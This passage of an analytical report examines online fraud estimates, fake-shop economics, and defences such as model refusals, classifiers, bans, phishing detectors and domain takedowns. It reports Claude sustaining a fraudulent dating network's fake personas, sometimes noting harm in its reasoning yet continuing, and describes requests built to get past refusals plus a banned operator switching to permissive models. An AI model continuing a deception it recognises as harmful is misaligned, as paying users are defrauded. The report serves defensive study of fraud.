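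The 14% is a share of victims, but the Consumer Federation of America applies it to money. That works only if victims who don't report lost as much, on average, as those who do. The federation states this assumption in its original March edition and concedes that people with larger losses may be more likely to report. It keeps the 14% because, it says, no established national estimate reliably measures the difference.

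But the survey that supplied the 14% also measured losses, which averaged $3,440 for victims who told the police and $700 for those who didn't. The 14% who reported therefore accounted for $1.46 billion of the $3.25 billion in total losses, or 45%. A multiplier based on losses would be about 2.2, which would raise $20.9 billion to $47 billion.

| Share of losses assumed to be reported | Where the share comes from | Implied losses in 2025 |
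|---|---|---|
| 10% | Victims who told the police, Global Anti-Scam Alliance survey, 2025 | $209bn |
| 14% | Victims who told the police, Morgan | $148bn |
| 26% | People who lost money to an online scam or attack and told the police, Pew Research Center, 2025 | $80bn |
| 45% | Money lost by victims who told the police, Morgan | $47bn |

The $47 billion isn't a reliable estimate either. Telling the police is different from filing a complaint with the FBI's centre. Only 10% of victims in Morgan's survey told any federal consumer agency, a group that includes the centre, so the FBI may hear about much less than 45% of the money. The survey also included ten or fewer victims of investment fraud, too few to estimate how often they report it, and investment fraud now accounts for the largest share of losses reported to the FBI, at 41%.

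The figures for 2017 itself are another reason to doubt the multiplier. The FBI's centre recorded just over $1.4 billion in losses that year, according to American Security Today (2018). Multiplying that by 7.1 gives about $10 billion, three times the $3.2 billion in Morgan's survey. Some of the gap exists because the FBI's total includes losses by companies, which the survey left out. Victims may also hide losses from interviewers. The federation cites research in which up to 78% of known victims failed to admit what had happened.

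The federation supports its result with a survey by IPX1031, a property-exchange company. In that survey, 30% of adults said they had fallen for a scam in the past year, and they lost $1,600 on average. Across 267 million adults, that comes to $128 billion, close to the federation's earlier estimate of $119 billion for 2024. But Morgan's survey found that only 1.25% of adults had lost money to fraud in a year. Online fraud has grown since 2017, but a 24-fold difference must come mostly from how the surveys defined a victim and asked the question. Because the federation's two estimates depend so much on their assumptions, they could easily agree by chance.

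Actual losses are well above $20.9 billion, but nobody knows by how much. It is fairer to say this than to call the federation's figure a floor, as the federation does. The FTC's estimate of what older Americans lost to fraud in 2024, which the federation also cites, ranges from $10.1 billion to $81.5 billion. A range shows this uncertainty better than a single number.

"Americans lost $148 billion" is too high even if the multiplier is right. About $14 billion of that comes from reported losses that the FBI didn't assign to any state, and people outside the United States suffered at least some of them. The federation's figures for each state add up to $134 billion, which matches its average loss of $1,009 per household across 132.7 million households.

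The Consumer Federation of America also multiplies the $893 million in losses that the FBI labels "AI related" by 7.1, to account for people who never complain. Its *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) says that AI-enabled fraud "added another $6.3 billion". The total already included these losses, because "AI related" is a label on complaints that the FBI had counted. About $659 million of the $893 million also carries the FBI's cryptocurrency label. The multiplier can't correct for people who complain without realising that a scammer used AI.

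### Deloitte's $40 billion

The most quoted forecast comes from the consultancy Deloitte, which predicts that generative AI "could enable" American fraud losses to climb from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion by 2027. The $12.3 billion can't be a measure of AI fraud, because it is close to the $12.5 billion that Americans and others reported losing to online crime of every kind in 2023. Later writers often treat it as one. Auto Finance News, for example, describes "losses tied to gen AI" as rising from $12.3 billion to $40 billion.

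To make the forecast, Deloitte scored each of the 26 types of fraud that the FBI tracks on how much generative AI might help criminals. It then chose growth rates for different types under conservative, middle and aggressive scenarios, using past trends and the judgement of its own fraud specialists. Expert judgement is a reasonable way to explore the future when data are scarce, but the effect of AI was an assumption in the forecast, so the result is not evidence of that effect.

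Losses could reach the forecast level without AI. Losses reported to the FBI rose from $6.9 billion in 2021 to $12.5 billion in 2023, and most of that increase came in 2022, before ChatGPT could have had much influence. If losses kept growing at the same annual percentage rate for another four years, they would reach $41 billion in 2027.

So far the total has stayed fairly close to Deloitte's forecast. Steady growth from $12.3 billion to $40 billion would pass through about $22 billion in 2025, and the FBI recorded $20.9 billion. Losses grew by 26% in 2025 and would now have to grow by 38% a year to reach $40 billion by 2027. Reaching that total would confirm the forecast for fraud losses but would not show how much of the increase was due to AI.

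Business email compromise is a better test, since Deloitte singles it out as a fraud that AI could help criminals carry out on a much larger scale. In the aggressive scenario, losses from AI-assisted email fraud reach about $11.5 billion by 2027. All business email compromise, with or without AI, cost $3.05 billion in 2025, only 3% more than in 2023. Such slow growth is hard to reconcile with a large effect from AI, given that language models write excellent business emails. Companies may have improved their payment checks enough to offset such an effect, but the total doesn't show whether they did.

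A separate Deloitte forecast covers authorised payment fraud and draws on 20 of the FTC's 48 fraud categories. In its middle scenario, losses grow about 16% a year, from $8.3 billion in 2024 to $14.9 billion in 2028. That is roughly half the growth rate in the $40 billion forecast. The two forecasts don't contradict each other, because they cover different frauds.

### Data that could isolate AI's contribution

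A fraudster's takings equal the number of people reached, multiplied by the share who pay and the average amount they pay. Loss figures record only the total, so they don't show which of these factors changed. If takings double, the fraudster may have used AI to write better messages, or may just have bought twice as many ads.

Investigators could start by estimating how often criminals use AI. They could examine the messages, recordings and websites from a random sample of complaints, whether or not the victims mentioned AI, and where possible check them against AI companies' records or the suspects' devices. They would record whether AI use in each case was shown, inferred or only suspected. Suppose criminals used AI in 300 of 1,000 sampled frauds, 30 of those victims noticed, and another 15 people blamed AI wrongly. The FBI's method would count 45 cases, while a thorough investigation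 would find 300, with a margin of error of about three percentage points.

That still wouldn't show how much of the money the criminals would have taken without AI. To find out, police with access to a scam network's payment records could check whether its income falls when an AI company bans its accounts, and whether it recovers once the network finds another model. Researchers could also compare countries. If AI mainly helps by translating, fraud should have grown most where few scammers spoke the language before models could write it well. Other things changed in those countries at the same time, so researchers would need data from several countries over several years.

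Better surveys would replace the borrowed multiplier. The Consumer Federation of America sensibly asks the FBI and the FTC to agree on common definitions and to estimate unreported cases and unreported money separately for each type of scam. Repeating the 2017 survey with enough victims of investment fraud to analyse could do much of this.

Fraud totals should also be compared with the number of transactions. Banks that handle payments through Britain's open banking system told Open Banking that fraud was growing broadly in line with the number of payments. If fake stores cheat 14% more people in a year when shoppers place 14% more orders online, each order is as risky as before.

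## The cost to honest sellers and buyers

Fraud loss figures cover only the money that fraudsters take, not the sales that honest shops lose because shoppers are afraid to buy from strangers. If everyone stopped buying from unknown shops, reported losses to fake stores would fall to zero, but honest newcomers would be ruined. Christopher Mufarrige, who heads consumer protection at the FTC, says that fraud is "preventing markets from operating efficiently". Since 1970, economists have had a model of how that could happen.

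### Akerlof's used cars

In *The Market for "Lemons"*, Akerlof (1970) used second-hand cars to show how a market can fail when sellers know more than buyers about the goods. "Lemon" is American slang for a bad car. When Akerlof shared the Nobel prize, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001) called the article probably the most important single contribution to the economics of information.

Suppose owners value their cars at anything from nothing to $2,000, spread evenly, and buyers value each car 50% more than its owner does. If buyers could judge quality, every car could sell at a price that suited both sides. But they can't, so all the cars sell at one price. At $1,000, only owners who value their cars below that will sell. Those cars are worth an average of $500 to their owners and $750 to buyers, so nobody will pay $1,000. If the price falls to $600, the owners of the better cars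 withdraw, and the average remaining car is worth only $450 to buyers. The same thing happens at every price, so all trade stops.

Akerlof applied this reasoning to dishonest sellers, arguing that the cost of dishonesty includes the honest business it drives out as well as the money buyers lose.

### The same argument for unknown shops

Suppose a lamp is worth $100 to a shopper and costs an honest shop $80 to supply. A share q of the shops is fake and delivers nothing. (Akerlof's own q is the share of good cars.) The shopper can't tell which shops are fake, so the most they will pay is

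100(1 − q)

If 10% of the shops are fake, a buyer will pay at most $90 for a product worth $100. Once more than 20% are fake, that limit falls below $80, honest shops can't cover their costs, and trade stops.

Now suppose that a cheated shopper gets back a share r of the price, p. On average, a purchase is then worth 100(1 − q) for the lamp plus qrp in refunds. The shopper breaks even when p equals that sum, which gives a limit of

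p = 100(1 − q)/(1 − qr)

| Share of fake shops (q) | Most a shopper will pay, no refunds | Most a shopper will pay, 80% refunds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $90 | $97.83 |
| 25% | $75 | $93.75 |
| 50% | $50 | $83.33 |
| 60% | $40 | $76.92 |

If a quarter of the shops are fake, trade continues only with refunds. At this level of refunds, it would continue until about 56% of the shops were fake.

The model assumes that shoppers know q, care only about the average outcome, and choose among the shops at random. It also assumes that fake shops charge the same price as honest ones and don't misuse card details. Shoppers who hate losing money or fear card theft would stop buying sooner, while those who can spot some of the fake shops would keep buying longer.

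Trade can also collapse well before q reaches 20% if some honest shops have higher costs. Suppose that out of 100 shops, 13 are fake, 40 are honest with costs of $90, and 47 are honest with costs of $80. Shoppers will pay at most $87, so the 40 costlier shops close. That leaves 13 fakes among 60 shops, or 22%, and shoppers will pay only $78. The other 47 honest shops then close too, just as the better cars disappear in Akerlof's example.

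Someone also has to pay for refunds. Suppose a quarter of the shops are fake, lamps sell for $90 and shoppers make 100 purchases. Fraudsters take $2,250, and the victims get back $1,800. The honest shops make $750 profit on their 75 sales, and the shoppers as a group end up $300 better off. Even if the honest shops and shoppers gave up all of these gains, a total of $1,050, they couldn't cover the refunds.

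If payment companies recover the money from the fraudsters, this isn't a problem. Otherwise banks, payment companies or their other customers have to subsidise the trade in lamps. If the honest lamp shops had to fund the refunds, they would raise their prices to cover the cost, and the fake shops would then charge the higher price too. Trade would stop at a q of about 17%, a lower q than with no refunds.

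### Where wary shoppers go

If the model is right, fear of fraud should lead shoppers to avoid unknown shops or look for some kind of guarantee. *The ripples of scams*, by Strange, Leader and Niblett, reports a survey of 8,359 British adults conducted for Which? in August and September 2025. Among people who had recently experienced a scam, or whose close friend or relative had, 73% gave safety as their main reason for shopping with well-known companies, compared with 59% of everyone else. People with scam experience were also more likely to use payment services such as PayPal (86% versus 78%).

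These gaps are consistent with the model, but scams may not have caused them. People who use PayPal a lot may shop online more and so run into more scams. The clearest accounts of changed habits come from a five-day online discussion among 29 people with experience of scams. One of them used to buy from unfamiliar sites with much better prices, but now avoids the sellers that Google suggests. Strange and colleagues say further research is needed to confirm the pattern.

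Most other surveys come from companies that sell protection against fraud. Russell reports that 51% of shoppers in a TrustedSite survey had abandoned a purchase because they doubted the business was legitimate, up from 46% in 2024. Presumably some of those businesses were fake and some of the shoppers bought the same thing elsewhere, so the figure doesn't measure lost trade.

*Consumers trust marketplaces more than brands online* (Tarre, 2026) reports a survey of more than 9,000 people in nine countries, who rated marketplaces as more trustworthy than buying directly from brands. The survey's co-publisher, G2A, runs a marketplace. PPC Land reports that in a survey of 1,029 American adults by BrandShield (2026), which sells brand protection, 42.4% said they would now buy only from sites affiliated with the brand. The two surveys differ on where shoppers feel safest, but neither result favors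 little-known shops.

Akerlof expected brand names, chains and guarantees to develop in markets like this, and warned that they could concentrate power. In the lamp example, if 10% of unknown shops are fake and buyers get no refunds, an honest newcomer can charge at most $90 on its own site. It could charge $100 on a marketplace that admits only honest sellers, so it would accept a commission of up to $10. If the share of fakes outside the marketplace rises to 20%, it would accept up to $20. Fraud elsewhere on the web therefore lets a trusted marketplace charge honest sellers more, unless other marketplaces compete for them. Surveys of trust don't measure commissions or the orders that small shops have lost to marketplaces, so they can't show whether this has happened.

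### A jeweller with the wrong name

Deanna Newman sells jewellery online from Ontario, Canada, under the name C'est la vie. In July 2025 Newman thanked customers in a Facebook post, and a few weeks later an angry stranger replied that the shop was a scam. Over the next month, people emailed, called and commented to demand refunds for goods that Newman had never sold. They had bought from C'est La Vie Birmingham, whose supposed owners, Patrick and Eileen, don't exist, according to the BBC's *'AI scammers stole my business name'*. The BBC links the scam to AI-generated images but doesn't explain how it identified them.

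Newman spent days researching the impostor, posted a video to prove that a real person was behind the shop, and redesigned the whole website. More visitors then seemed to browse without buying. Newman told the Associated Press, in a story carried by The Republic, that the bad reviews and complaints hurt sales. That could well be right, since YouGov found that mostly negative feedback drives away 67% of American shoppers. But Newman gave no sales figures, and at least one mistaken customer placed an order out of sympathy for a bereavement the scammers made up.

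The fraudsters may never have heard of Newman. "C'est la vie" is a common phrase, and Newman says the two sites looked completely different. A shop can therefore be harmed this way even if nobody intends to copy it.

Other small sellers have complained of deliberate copying. PYMNTS's *Scammers Pose as Small Business to Sell Knockoff Goods* cites a Wall Street Journal report from June 2024 in which online businesses said they were losing customers to fraudsters who used their videos and logos. The Dutch Chamber of Commerce (KVK) advises firms in this position in *Help! A fake online shop is misusing my name* (2021), which warns that they may get calls from angry suppliers as well as customers.

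These cases show that some sellers are harmed, but not how many or how badly. Researchers could find out by comparing the sales of cloned brands with those of similar brands that nobody cloned. They could start with nebty's public database of the cloned shops in the DoppelCart network.

### Honest customers turned away

Shops can't always tell honest customers from fraudsters either, so they use software to refuse suspicious orders, including some from honest customers. If the lamp shop charges $100, it makes $20 on an honest order. If it accepts an order paid for with a stolen card and the bank later takes the money back, it loses the lamp, which cost it $80. The shop therefore does better to refuse any order with more than a 20% chance of being fraudulent. Among orders with a 25% chance, it would turn away three honest customers for every fraudster and still save money.

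Estimates of how often shops refuse honest orders vary widely. Signifyd, which sells fraud filters, cites a worldwide average of 1.51% of online sales and says most merchants' own figures run as high as 10% of orders. PYMNTS's *47% of Merchants Report False Declines Cost Them Sales* reports that nearly half of merchants put the share of honest orders they refuse at up to 5%, and gives an estimate of $50 billion in lost revenue across the industry. These figures involve a lot of guesswork because a shop rarely learns whether an order it refused was honest. Much of the $50 billion may have gone to other shops, or to the same shop once the customer tried another card.

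It is unclear whether the problem is growing. Verifi's *The evolution of first-party misuse* (2025) reports that the share of orders merchants rejected for any reason fell from 5.8% to 5.0%. Visa's *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* (2026), based on the following year's survey of 1,278 merchants, says wrongful refusals "may also be on the rise". Merchants in that survey put fraud at 3.5% of orders, up from 3.0%, but reported fewer kinds of attack. The new sample had a larger share of merchants from Europe and Latin America, which could account for some of the changes. None of these figures separates AI-enabled fraud from other fraud.

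### Complaints about clothes

People in Britain often cite complaints about clothes as evidence of how AI-made product pictures affect shoppers. Citizens Advice (2026), a charity that runs a consumer helpline, received 17,744 complaints about clothing and footwear in 2025, up 21% from 14,620 in 2024. Hannah, one of the shoppers who complained, paid £35 for a jacket from a company that claimed to be in London's Covent Garden. She received a different jacket that smelled cheap, and the company told her to return it to China at her own expense.

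*Fashion Complaints Hit 18,000 as AI Supercharges Retail Scams* (Fisher, 2026) says that retailers' use of AI contributed to the complaints. Citizens Advice didn't count how many involved AI. Its only evidence is a remark by its consumer expert, Jane Parsons, that AI makes it easier to trick people with misleading images. The 18,000 total covers every kind of complaint about clothes, including 2,569 about purchases in physical shops. Faulty goods were the most common problem, followed by late or missing deliveries and trouble with returns.

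Only about 1,400 complaints, or one in 13, involved a scam. Total complaints rose by 3,124, so even if there had been no scam complaints in 2024, scams would account for less than half of the increase. That calculation depends on how the helpline sorted complaints, and the helpline may have recorded some misleading sales as faulty goods. The figures also don't show whether people bought more clothes online in 2025.

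### Online sales are still growing

Online sales in the United States are growing faster than sales in physical shops, which suggests that fraud is not driving shoppers off the internet. Online sales reached $347.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Online Retail Sales Hit $347.3 Billion as Q3 Growth Slows* (2026). The yearly growth rates below come from the Census Bureau's *Quarterly Retail E-Commerce Sales 1st Quarter 2026* (2026), its *Quarterly Retail E-Commerce Sales* (2026) for the second quarter, and PYMNTS's *eCommerce Captures Nearly a Third of US Retail Sales Growth* (2026) for the third.

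| Quarter | Online sales, growth on a year earlier | All retail sales, growth on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 5.2% | 4.4% |
| Q2 2025 | 5.4% | 3.9% |
| Q3 2025 | 5.3% | 4.1% |
| Q4 2025 | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Q1 2026 | 9.8% | 3.9% |
| Q2 2026 | 12.2% | 6.7% |
| Q3 2026 | 10.4% | 5.6% |

The Census Bureau doesn't adjust these figures for rising prices, so the volume of goods grew by less. But online sales have grown faster than total retail sales in every quarter, and by a wider margin in 2026 than in most of 2025. Sales totals can't rule out that fraud slowed this growth.

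British figures are weaker but show the same trend. In October 2026, online sales of non-food goods were 1.8% higher than a year earlier, while sales in physical shops fell by 1.1%, according to Xinhua's *Britain's retail sales modest in October* (2026). The British Retail Consortium, which collected the data, attributed this partly to dreary weather. Britons were already doing 28.1% of their retail spending online in October 2025, according to the Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2025).

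Trade as a whole may have held up because fraudsters take too small a share of the money to stop it. Americans reported losing $434.4 million to online shopping fraud in 2024, Leppert writes, and they spend about $1.2 trillion a year online. Even if victims reported only one dollar in every 25 lost, fraudsters would be taking about 1% of that spending, far below the 20% at which trade in lamps stops in the model. Most of the rest goes to shops that buyers already know.

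Unknown shops could still be in serious trouble. If they received 5% of online spending and all the fraud took place among them, fake shops would take about 18% of the money spent there, which is close to the limit. Both the 5% and the one dollar in 25 are invented, and nobody has measured the real share. But a collapse in such a small part of the market would barely show in the national total.

Fraud has therefore not undermined total online trade so far. It did undermine trade for Newman, and it probably does for many new shops without a known name, although the evidence for that is mostly surveys and individual cases. American sales figures can't show whether this is true of new shops, because since April 2025 they have left out businesses with no paid employees, which include many of the smallest online shops.

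## Blocking fraud in AI models, browsers and domain registration

Shoppers would have less reason to avoid new shops if fewer fake ones reached them. AI companies can refuse to help build a fake store, browsers and mail filters can warn people about it, and domain registrars and hosting companies can take it offline. All of them must act on incomplete evidence, and an honest shop in its first week can look a lot like a fake one.

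### Refusals, classifiers and bans

AI companies train their models to refuse requests that look harmful. They also run classifiers, separate programs that block or flag suspicious requests and answers. Investigators follow up on flagged accounts, look for others run by the same people, and ban them.

Refusals work best when the harmful purpose is obvious, which it usually isn't with a login page, since honest programmers need those too. Ji and colleagues tested models with requests designed to get around refusals. The models refused 1.5% of the time when the request only described the page, and 6.6% when it also included the real page's code, which makes the copying more obvious. GPT 5 refused about twice as often for Wells Fargo as for Facebook, a difference that might push fraudsters towards brands for which models refuse less often.

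A fraud can also consist entirely of messages that look harmless one at a time. The dating-app network that Anthropic disrupted used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people, who chatted with at least 25,000 users in two weeks of April 2026. The owner advertised the apps as fully human, but Claude held the conversations itself, and hired workers handled things it couldn't do, such as video calls. The Cambodian scammers, by contrast, had used ChatGPT to help people write messages.

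The owner's instructions to Claude read like those for an ordinary role-play app, and no single conversation showed that users were paying under a false belief. Claude stayed in character in almost every conversation Anthropic sampled. In a few, it recognised the harm in its reasoning, for example when a user mentioned a serious illness, but carried on. A classifier that reads one conversation at a time would also struggle to detect the fraud, because the evidence lay in how the whole business worked.

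A ban interrupts a fraud but may not end it. The dating network got its access through resellers, which helped it switch between accounts. In an unrelated case involving virus research, Anthropic banned a platform, but its operator returned within days and then changed the platform to send biology requests to more permissive models. A fraudster could do the same, or run an open model that no company monitors. OpenAI warned in February 2026 that offenders may use different models at different stages of their work, in which case each company sees only part of it.

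Company reports can establish that certain people misused a model and what they asked it to do, but not how many others went unnoticed. A company that bans 100 fraudsters may have caught nearly all of those using its model, or one in 50.

An independent list of offenders would help estimate what share of scammers an AI company catches, which is more informative than any count of bans. Suppose a messaging service identified 200 scammers who used a particular AI model, and the model's maker had already banned 60 of them. That would suggest the maker catches about 30% of the scammers using its model, as long as the two companies don't tend to notice the same people.

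### Blocklists and brand matching

A blocklist is a list of addresses known to be fraudulent, which a browser can check almost instantly before loading a page. But Dalton, Pargi and colleagues (2025) point out in *PhreshPhish* that blocklists can't recognise a new phishing site that nobody has reported. Many phishing pages also sit on legitimate services, such as Blogspot, that host anyone's content. Blocking all of Blogspot would harm many honest users, so the list has to name individual pages.

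Fraudsters can create those addresses in bulk. Google alleges that a phishing operation called Outsider used 9,000 fake websites and more than a million fraudulent addresses, according to The News International's *Google files lawsuit against Chinese cybercrime group over Gemini AI abuse* (2026). That is over 100 addresses per site on average, so a list of exact addresses would always be out of date.

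Mail and text-message filters can also use blocklists and check the sender and wording. Language models have made the wording a weaker clue. Chen and colleagues tested ten phishing detectors, half of them from industry, on messages generated with language models in different ways. They conclude that defences need testing against a range of models and methods, since success against one is weak evidence of success against the rest.

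Brand matching can catch a cloned site before anyone reports it. As *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) explains, a detector identifies the brand a page claims to represent, then checks whether that brand owns the page's address. For example, a PayPal login page at an address PayPal doesn't own is very probably phishing.

Phishpedia, a detector from 2021, identifies the brand shown on a web page by its logo. It takes a screenshot of the page, and one neural network marks the areas that look like logos. A second network compares each area with a collection of known logos, and can match different versions of the same logo. If a logo is similar enough and the page's address isn't one of that brand's own, Phishpedia reports phishing and names the brand. *Phishpedia*, by Lin, Liu and colleagues, describes a 30-day trial in which the detector found 1,704 new phishing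 sites. VirusTotal, a service that combines many security scanners, had no report of about two-thirds of them.

Ji and colleagues ran Phishpedia on the 28,121 AI-generated login pages from PhishGen that displayed properly. It flagged only 15.5% of them, compared with 53.1% of the 64 real phishing kits. The main reason is that most generated pages had no recognisable logo. Kits come with the brand's real logo file, but a language model often fails to redraw the logo in code. A separate image-recognition tool found the right logo on 42.2% of the kits and 18.2% of the generated pages.

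The best copies were often the easiest to detect. GPT 4.1 reproduced the logo on 84.6% of its Facebook pages, and Phishpedia flagged 87.5% of them. Missing logos explain only some of the undetected pages, however. Llama 4 reproduced the logo on 44.3% of its PayPal pages, yet Phishpedia flagged only 1.9%. The image-recognition tool also missed some logos, finding none on the Wells Fargo kits even though Phishpedia flagged 47.4% of them.

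Brand matching is less useful against fake stores than against login pages. The *Phishpedia* (2021) project page offers a list of 181 protected brands, while the clones in the DoppelCart network imitated more than 44,000. A longer list would help with clones, but not with the retiring cap maker's shop, which didn't copy a known brand.

Logos can also cause false alarms, because an honest shop may show Facebook's logo on a sign-in button. A later detector, PhishIntention, therefore also checks whether the page is asking for login details. *Inferring Phishing Intention via Webpage Appearance and Dynamics*, by Liu, Lin and colleagues, reports a field trial in which PhishIntention found 1,942 new phishing pages and raised 139 false alarms. The best older detector found a similar number but raised 1,033 false alarms.

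### Language models that read the page

A language model can identify a brand from a page's text when the logo is missing. The KnowPhish system adds a language model to the usual visual checks and builds its list of brands automatically. Ji and colleagues suggest treating a brand's name next to a login or payment form as a warning sign. This would catch many of the pages they generated, but it would also flag a legitimate shop that writes "Pay with PayPal" beside its checkout. The detector would still have to determine whether a page is impersonating PayPal or only accepts it as payment.

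Ji and colleagues also recommend checking a page's code for traces of AI, such as missing font settings. These traces could help show that a model wrote the page, but honest shops use AI website builders too.

*How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?* (Ji and Kim, 2025) tested detectors on 19,131 real phishing pages from 2024 and 243 legitimate ones. The language models received each page's address, code and screenshot.

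| Detector | Phishing pages caught | Honest pages wrongly flagged | Average seconds per phishing page |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 4.1 | 93.9% | 2.9% | 5.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 90.5% | 6.2% | 2.7 |
| Phishpedia | 35.2% | 2.5% | 1.1 |
| PhishIntention | 27.9% | 0.4% | 1.2 |

The language models caught far more phishing, but the test gives little evidence of how they would treat a new shop, because its honest pages belonged to brands that phishers imitate. GPT 4.1's false alarm rate of 2.9% is based on seven of 243 honest pages, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 6%. It also gave an uncertain verdict on another 22% of the honest pages. Ji and Kim found that false alarms came mainly from the models' sensitivity to requests for data, which every online checkout has to make.

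Speed is another obstacle. Dalton and colleagues say a browser needs an answer within a few hundred milliseconds, and GPT 4.1 took over five seconds. A slow model could still check suspicious sites in the background and add the bad ones to a blocklist. Both language models in the table are now old, so newer ones may well be faster and more accurate. *Phishing the Phishers with SpecularNet* (2026) proposes a detector that needs no list of brands, because comparing pages with outside references requires costly infrastructure.

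These detectors can't assess content they don't receive. *PhishLumos* (2025) used addresses that analysts at Japan's national computer emergency team had confirmed as phishing, and found that automated tools often failed to retrieve the phishing content. Some fraudsters show scanners a harmless page, as they do with ad reviewers. PhishLumos therefore also examines the infrastructure behind a site.

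### Why most warnings could be wrong

Even a detector with low error rates can give mostly false warnings if fake shops are rare. For example, if 1 in 1,000 shop visits is to a fake shop, 100,000 visits include 100 to fake shops and 99,900 to honest ones. A detector that catches 95% of the fakes and wrongly flags 1% of the honest shops would give 95 correct warnings and 999 false ones, so only about 9% of its warnings would be right.

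In general, if p is the share of visits that go to fake shops, d the share of fakes that the detector catches, and f the share of honest shops that it wrongly flags, then

share of warnings that are right = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Even if the detector caught every fake shop, the share of correct warnings would still be only 9%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 49%. For 90% of warnings to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 9,500 honest shops.

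Dalton and colleagues measured this effect on real pages collected between July 2024 and December 2025. They set each detector to catch 90% of the phishing pages and varied how common phishing was. The table shows the share of warnings that were correct.

| Phishing pages in the test | GTE, a text model trained on examples | Gemini 2.5 Pro, no examples | Simple linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 97.5% | 93.5% | 89.6% |
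| 5% | 85.8% | 78.6% | 59.5% |
| 1% | 54.3% | 41.5% | 21.9% |
| 0.1% | 15.6% | 7.2% | 3.0% |

The same model can therefore look excellent or useless depending on the test. Many published results, including Phishpedia's, come from tests in which about half the pages are phishing. Dalton and colleagues made their test harder by removing some of the easiest phishing pages, so a browser might do somewhat better in ordinary use. The share of fake shops among those people visit is also unknown, and it is probably much higher among shops they reach through advertisements than among all shops.

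### Registration and takedown

A fraudster gets a domain name by paying a registrar, which enters the name with the registry that runs the ending, such as .shop. Registrars let customers automate the process because honest companies buy names in bulk, for instance to protect a brand. A fraudster's program can register thousands of names, point them at a server and put a copy of the same shop at each one.

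A takedown usually begins when someone, often a security company working for the copied brand, sends evidence to the host or registrar. The host can delete the pages, and the registrar can stop the address from working. If only the host acts, the fraudster can upload the files to another host and keep the address, but if only the registrar acts, they can keep the server and need only a new address.

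Since April 2024, contracts with ICANN, the organisation that coordinates domain names, have required registrars to act promptly on well-supported reports of phishing. This requirement clearly covers a cloned login page, but it is harder to apply to a shop with an invented name that never delivers its goods, because the contracts cover phishing, malware and similar abuse, not non-delivery. Disguised pages are also hard to act on, since the employee who checks a report may see nothing wrong.

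No single figure reliably shows how long fraudulent sites survive. Phishing pages can vanish quickly, so Dalton and colleagues tried to copy them within minutes of a report. Ji and Kim couldn't reach a third of the 445,011 phishing addresses they tried, but that third includes network errors as well as closed sites. Fake stores may last longer, since many DoppelCart sites were still online in November.

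A takedown has to be fast to make a cheap store unprofitable. The $100 coat shop breaks even after reaching 2,000 people, so if it reaches 1,000 a day, a takedown on the third day is too late.

Removing stores one at a time also does little against a large network. BogusBazaar averaged only about 13 orders per domain, so closing any one of them would have protected few shoppers. Suspending a whole network at once would be more effective. All the DoppelCart addresses that nebty published ended in .shop, so a single registry could have acted on them all. Limits on bulk registration by new customers could slow the next network down and would not affect an honest coat shop, which needs only one address.

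### Suing the sellers of phishing kits

One kit seller can supply many fraudsters, so shutting down the seller could prevent more fraud than removing the fraudsters' sites one by one. In November 2025 Google sued the people behind Lighthouse, a Chinese phishing-kit business. Fraudsters had allegedly used the kit to create 200,000 fake sites in 20 days, according to TechRadar's *Google sues Chinese hacker group which allegedly stole $1 billion*. Templates alone could produce sites at that rate, so the number isn't evidence of AI use.

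Google didn't expect to bring the defendants to trial. Its general counsel, Halimah DeLaine Prado, told Michigan Public (2025) that the aim was deterrence and a ruling Google could show other companies when asking them to remove parts of the network. heise online's *Google sues phishing cartel* explains that defendants who are unidentified or in China have little to fear in the short term and are unlikely to appear in court. The court would then probably rule against them by default.

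Such a ruling could still put pressure on hosting companies. Silent Push found that Tencent and Alibaba hosted most sites made with these Chinese kits (Krebs on Security, 2025). Merrill, a security researcher, suggested that Google could take a judgment to both companies and threaten to add them to the case if they didn't remove the sites. Merrill thought this could raise the phishers' costs if Google kept doing it.

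The Lighthouse suit didn't end the trade in phishing software. In June 2026 Google sued the group behind Outsider over "plug-and-play" software that allegedly used Gemini and other AI tools to help scammers build sites, according to Law360's *Google Sues Phishing Ring Over Using AI To Build Scam Sites*. Google is well placed to know about misuse of Gemini, but its account of the group is an allegation. If that account is right, Gemini's safeguards didn't prevent the misuse.

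Сизов (2026), in *Google подав до суду на китайську кіберзлочинну організацію*, reports that the kit cost $88 a week or $200 a month. The FBI says that criminals had used it since July 2023 to steal at least 3.87 million cards, with estimated losses of $1.9 billion. Outsider was therefore already operating when Google sued Lighthouse, and that suit evidently didn't deter its operators. The FBI's estimate covers all use of the kit, with or without AI.

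This time the FBI, working with Google and the network company Lumen, also seized several of the group's domains, along with Shopify storefronts and accounts used to test the kit. Fadilpašić (2026), in *FBI takes out huge AI-powered phishing service using over a million URLs*, also lists servers, Telegram bots and money among the seizures. A New York judge then barred the group from using Gemini and other AI tools for text-message scams, according to Law360's *Google Gets Judge To Block 'Outsider Enterprise' Phishing*. The group's members are unidentified and can easily ignore such an order, so the seizures probably hurt them more. Even those losses may be temporary if the developers kept a copy of their software.

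### What faster blocking would cost honest shops

Blocking fake stores saves shoppers money, but honest shops lose sales when they are blocked by mistake. The earlier advertising example allows a rough comparison. Each visit to a fake store cost shoppers an average of $1.60, and each visit to an honest shop earned it 40 cents. At those rates, over 100,000 visits, the detector with the 1% false-alarm rate would save shoppers $152 by stopping 95 visits to fake stores. It would also cost honest shops about $400 by stopping 999 visits to them.

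On these figures, blocking does more good than harm only if the false-alarm rate is below about 0.4%. The threshold would be higher if fake stores also stole card details, or if shoppers often ignored the warnings about honest shops. It would be lower if the blocked honest shops had regular customers who would have come back.

The $400 also wouldn't be spread evenly. A browser that flags a shop will normally flag it for every visitor, so a few unlucky shops could lose most of their trade. New shops are again the most likely to be flagged, because a recently registered address counts against them.

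Browsers and registrars could avoid much of this harm by matching their response to the strength of the evidence. They can reasonably block a page at once if it copies PayPal's login form at an address PayPal doesn't own, since an honest business has almost no reason to publish such a page. If the only evidence against a coat shop is that its address is nine days old, the browser could tell the shopper the site is new and still let them in.

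## Verifying sellers and tracing the origin of content

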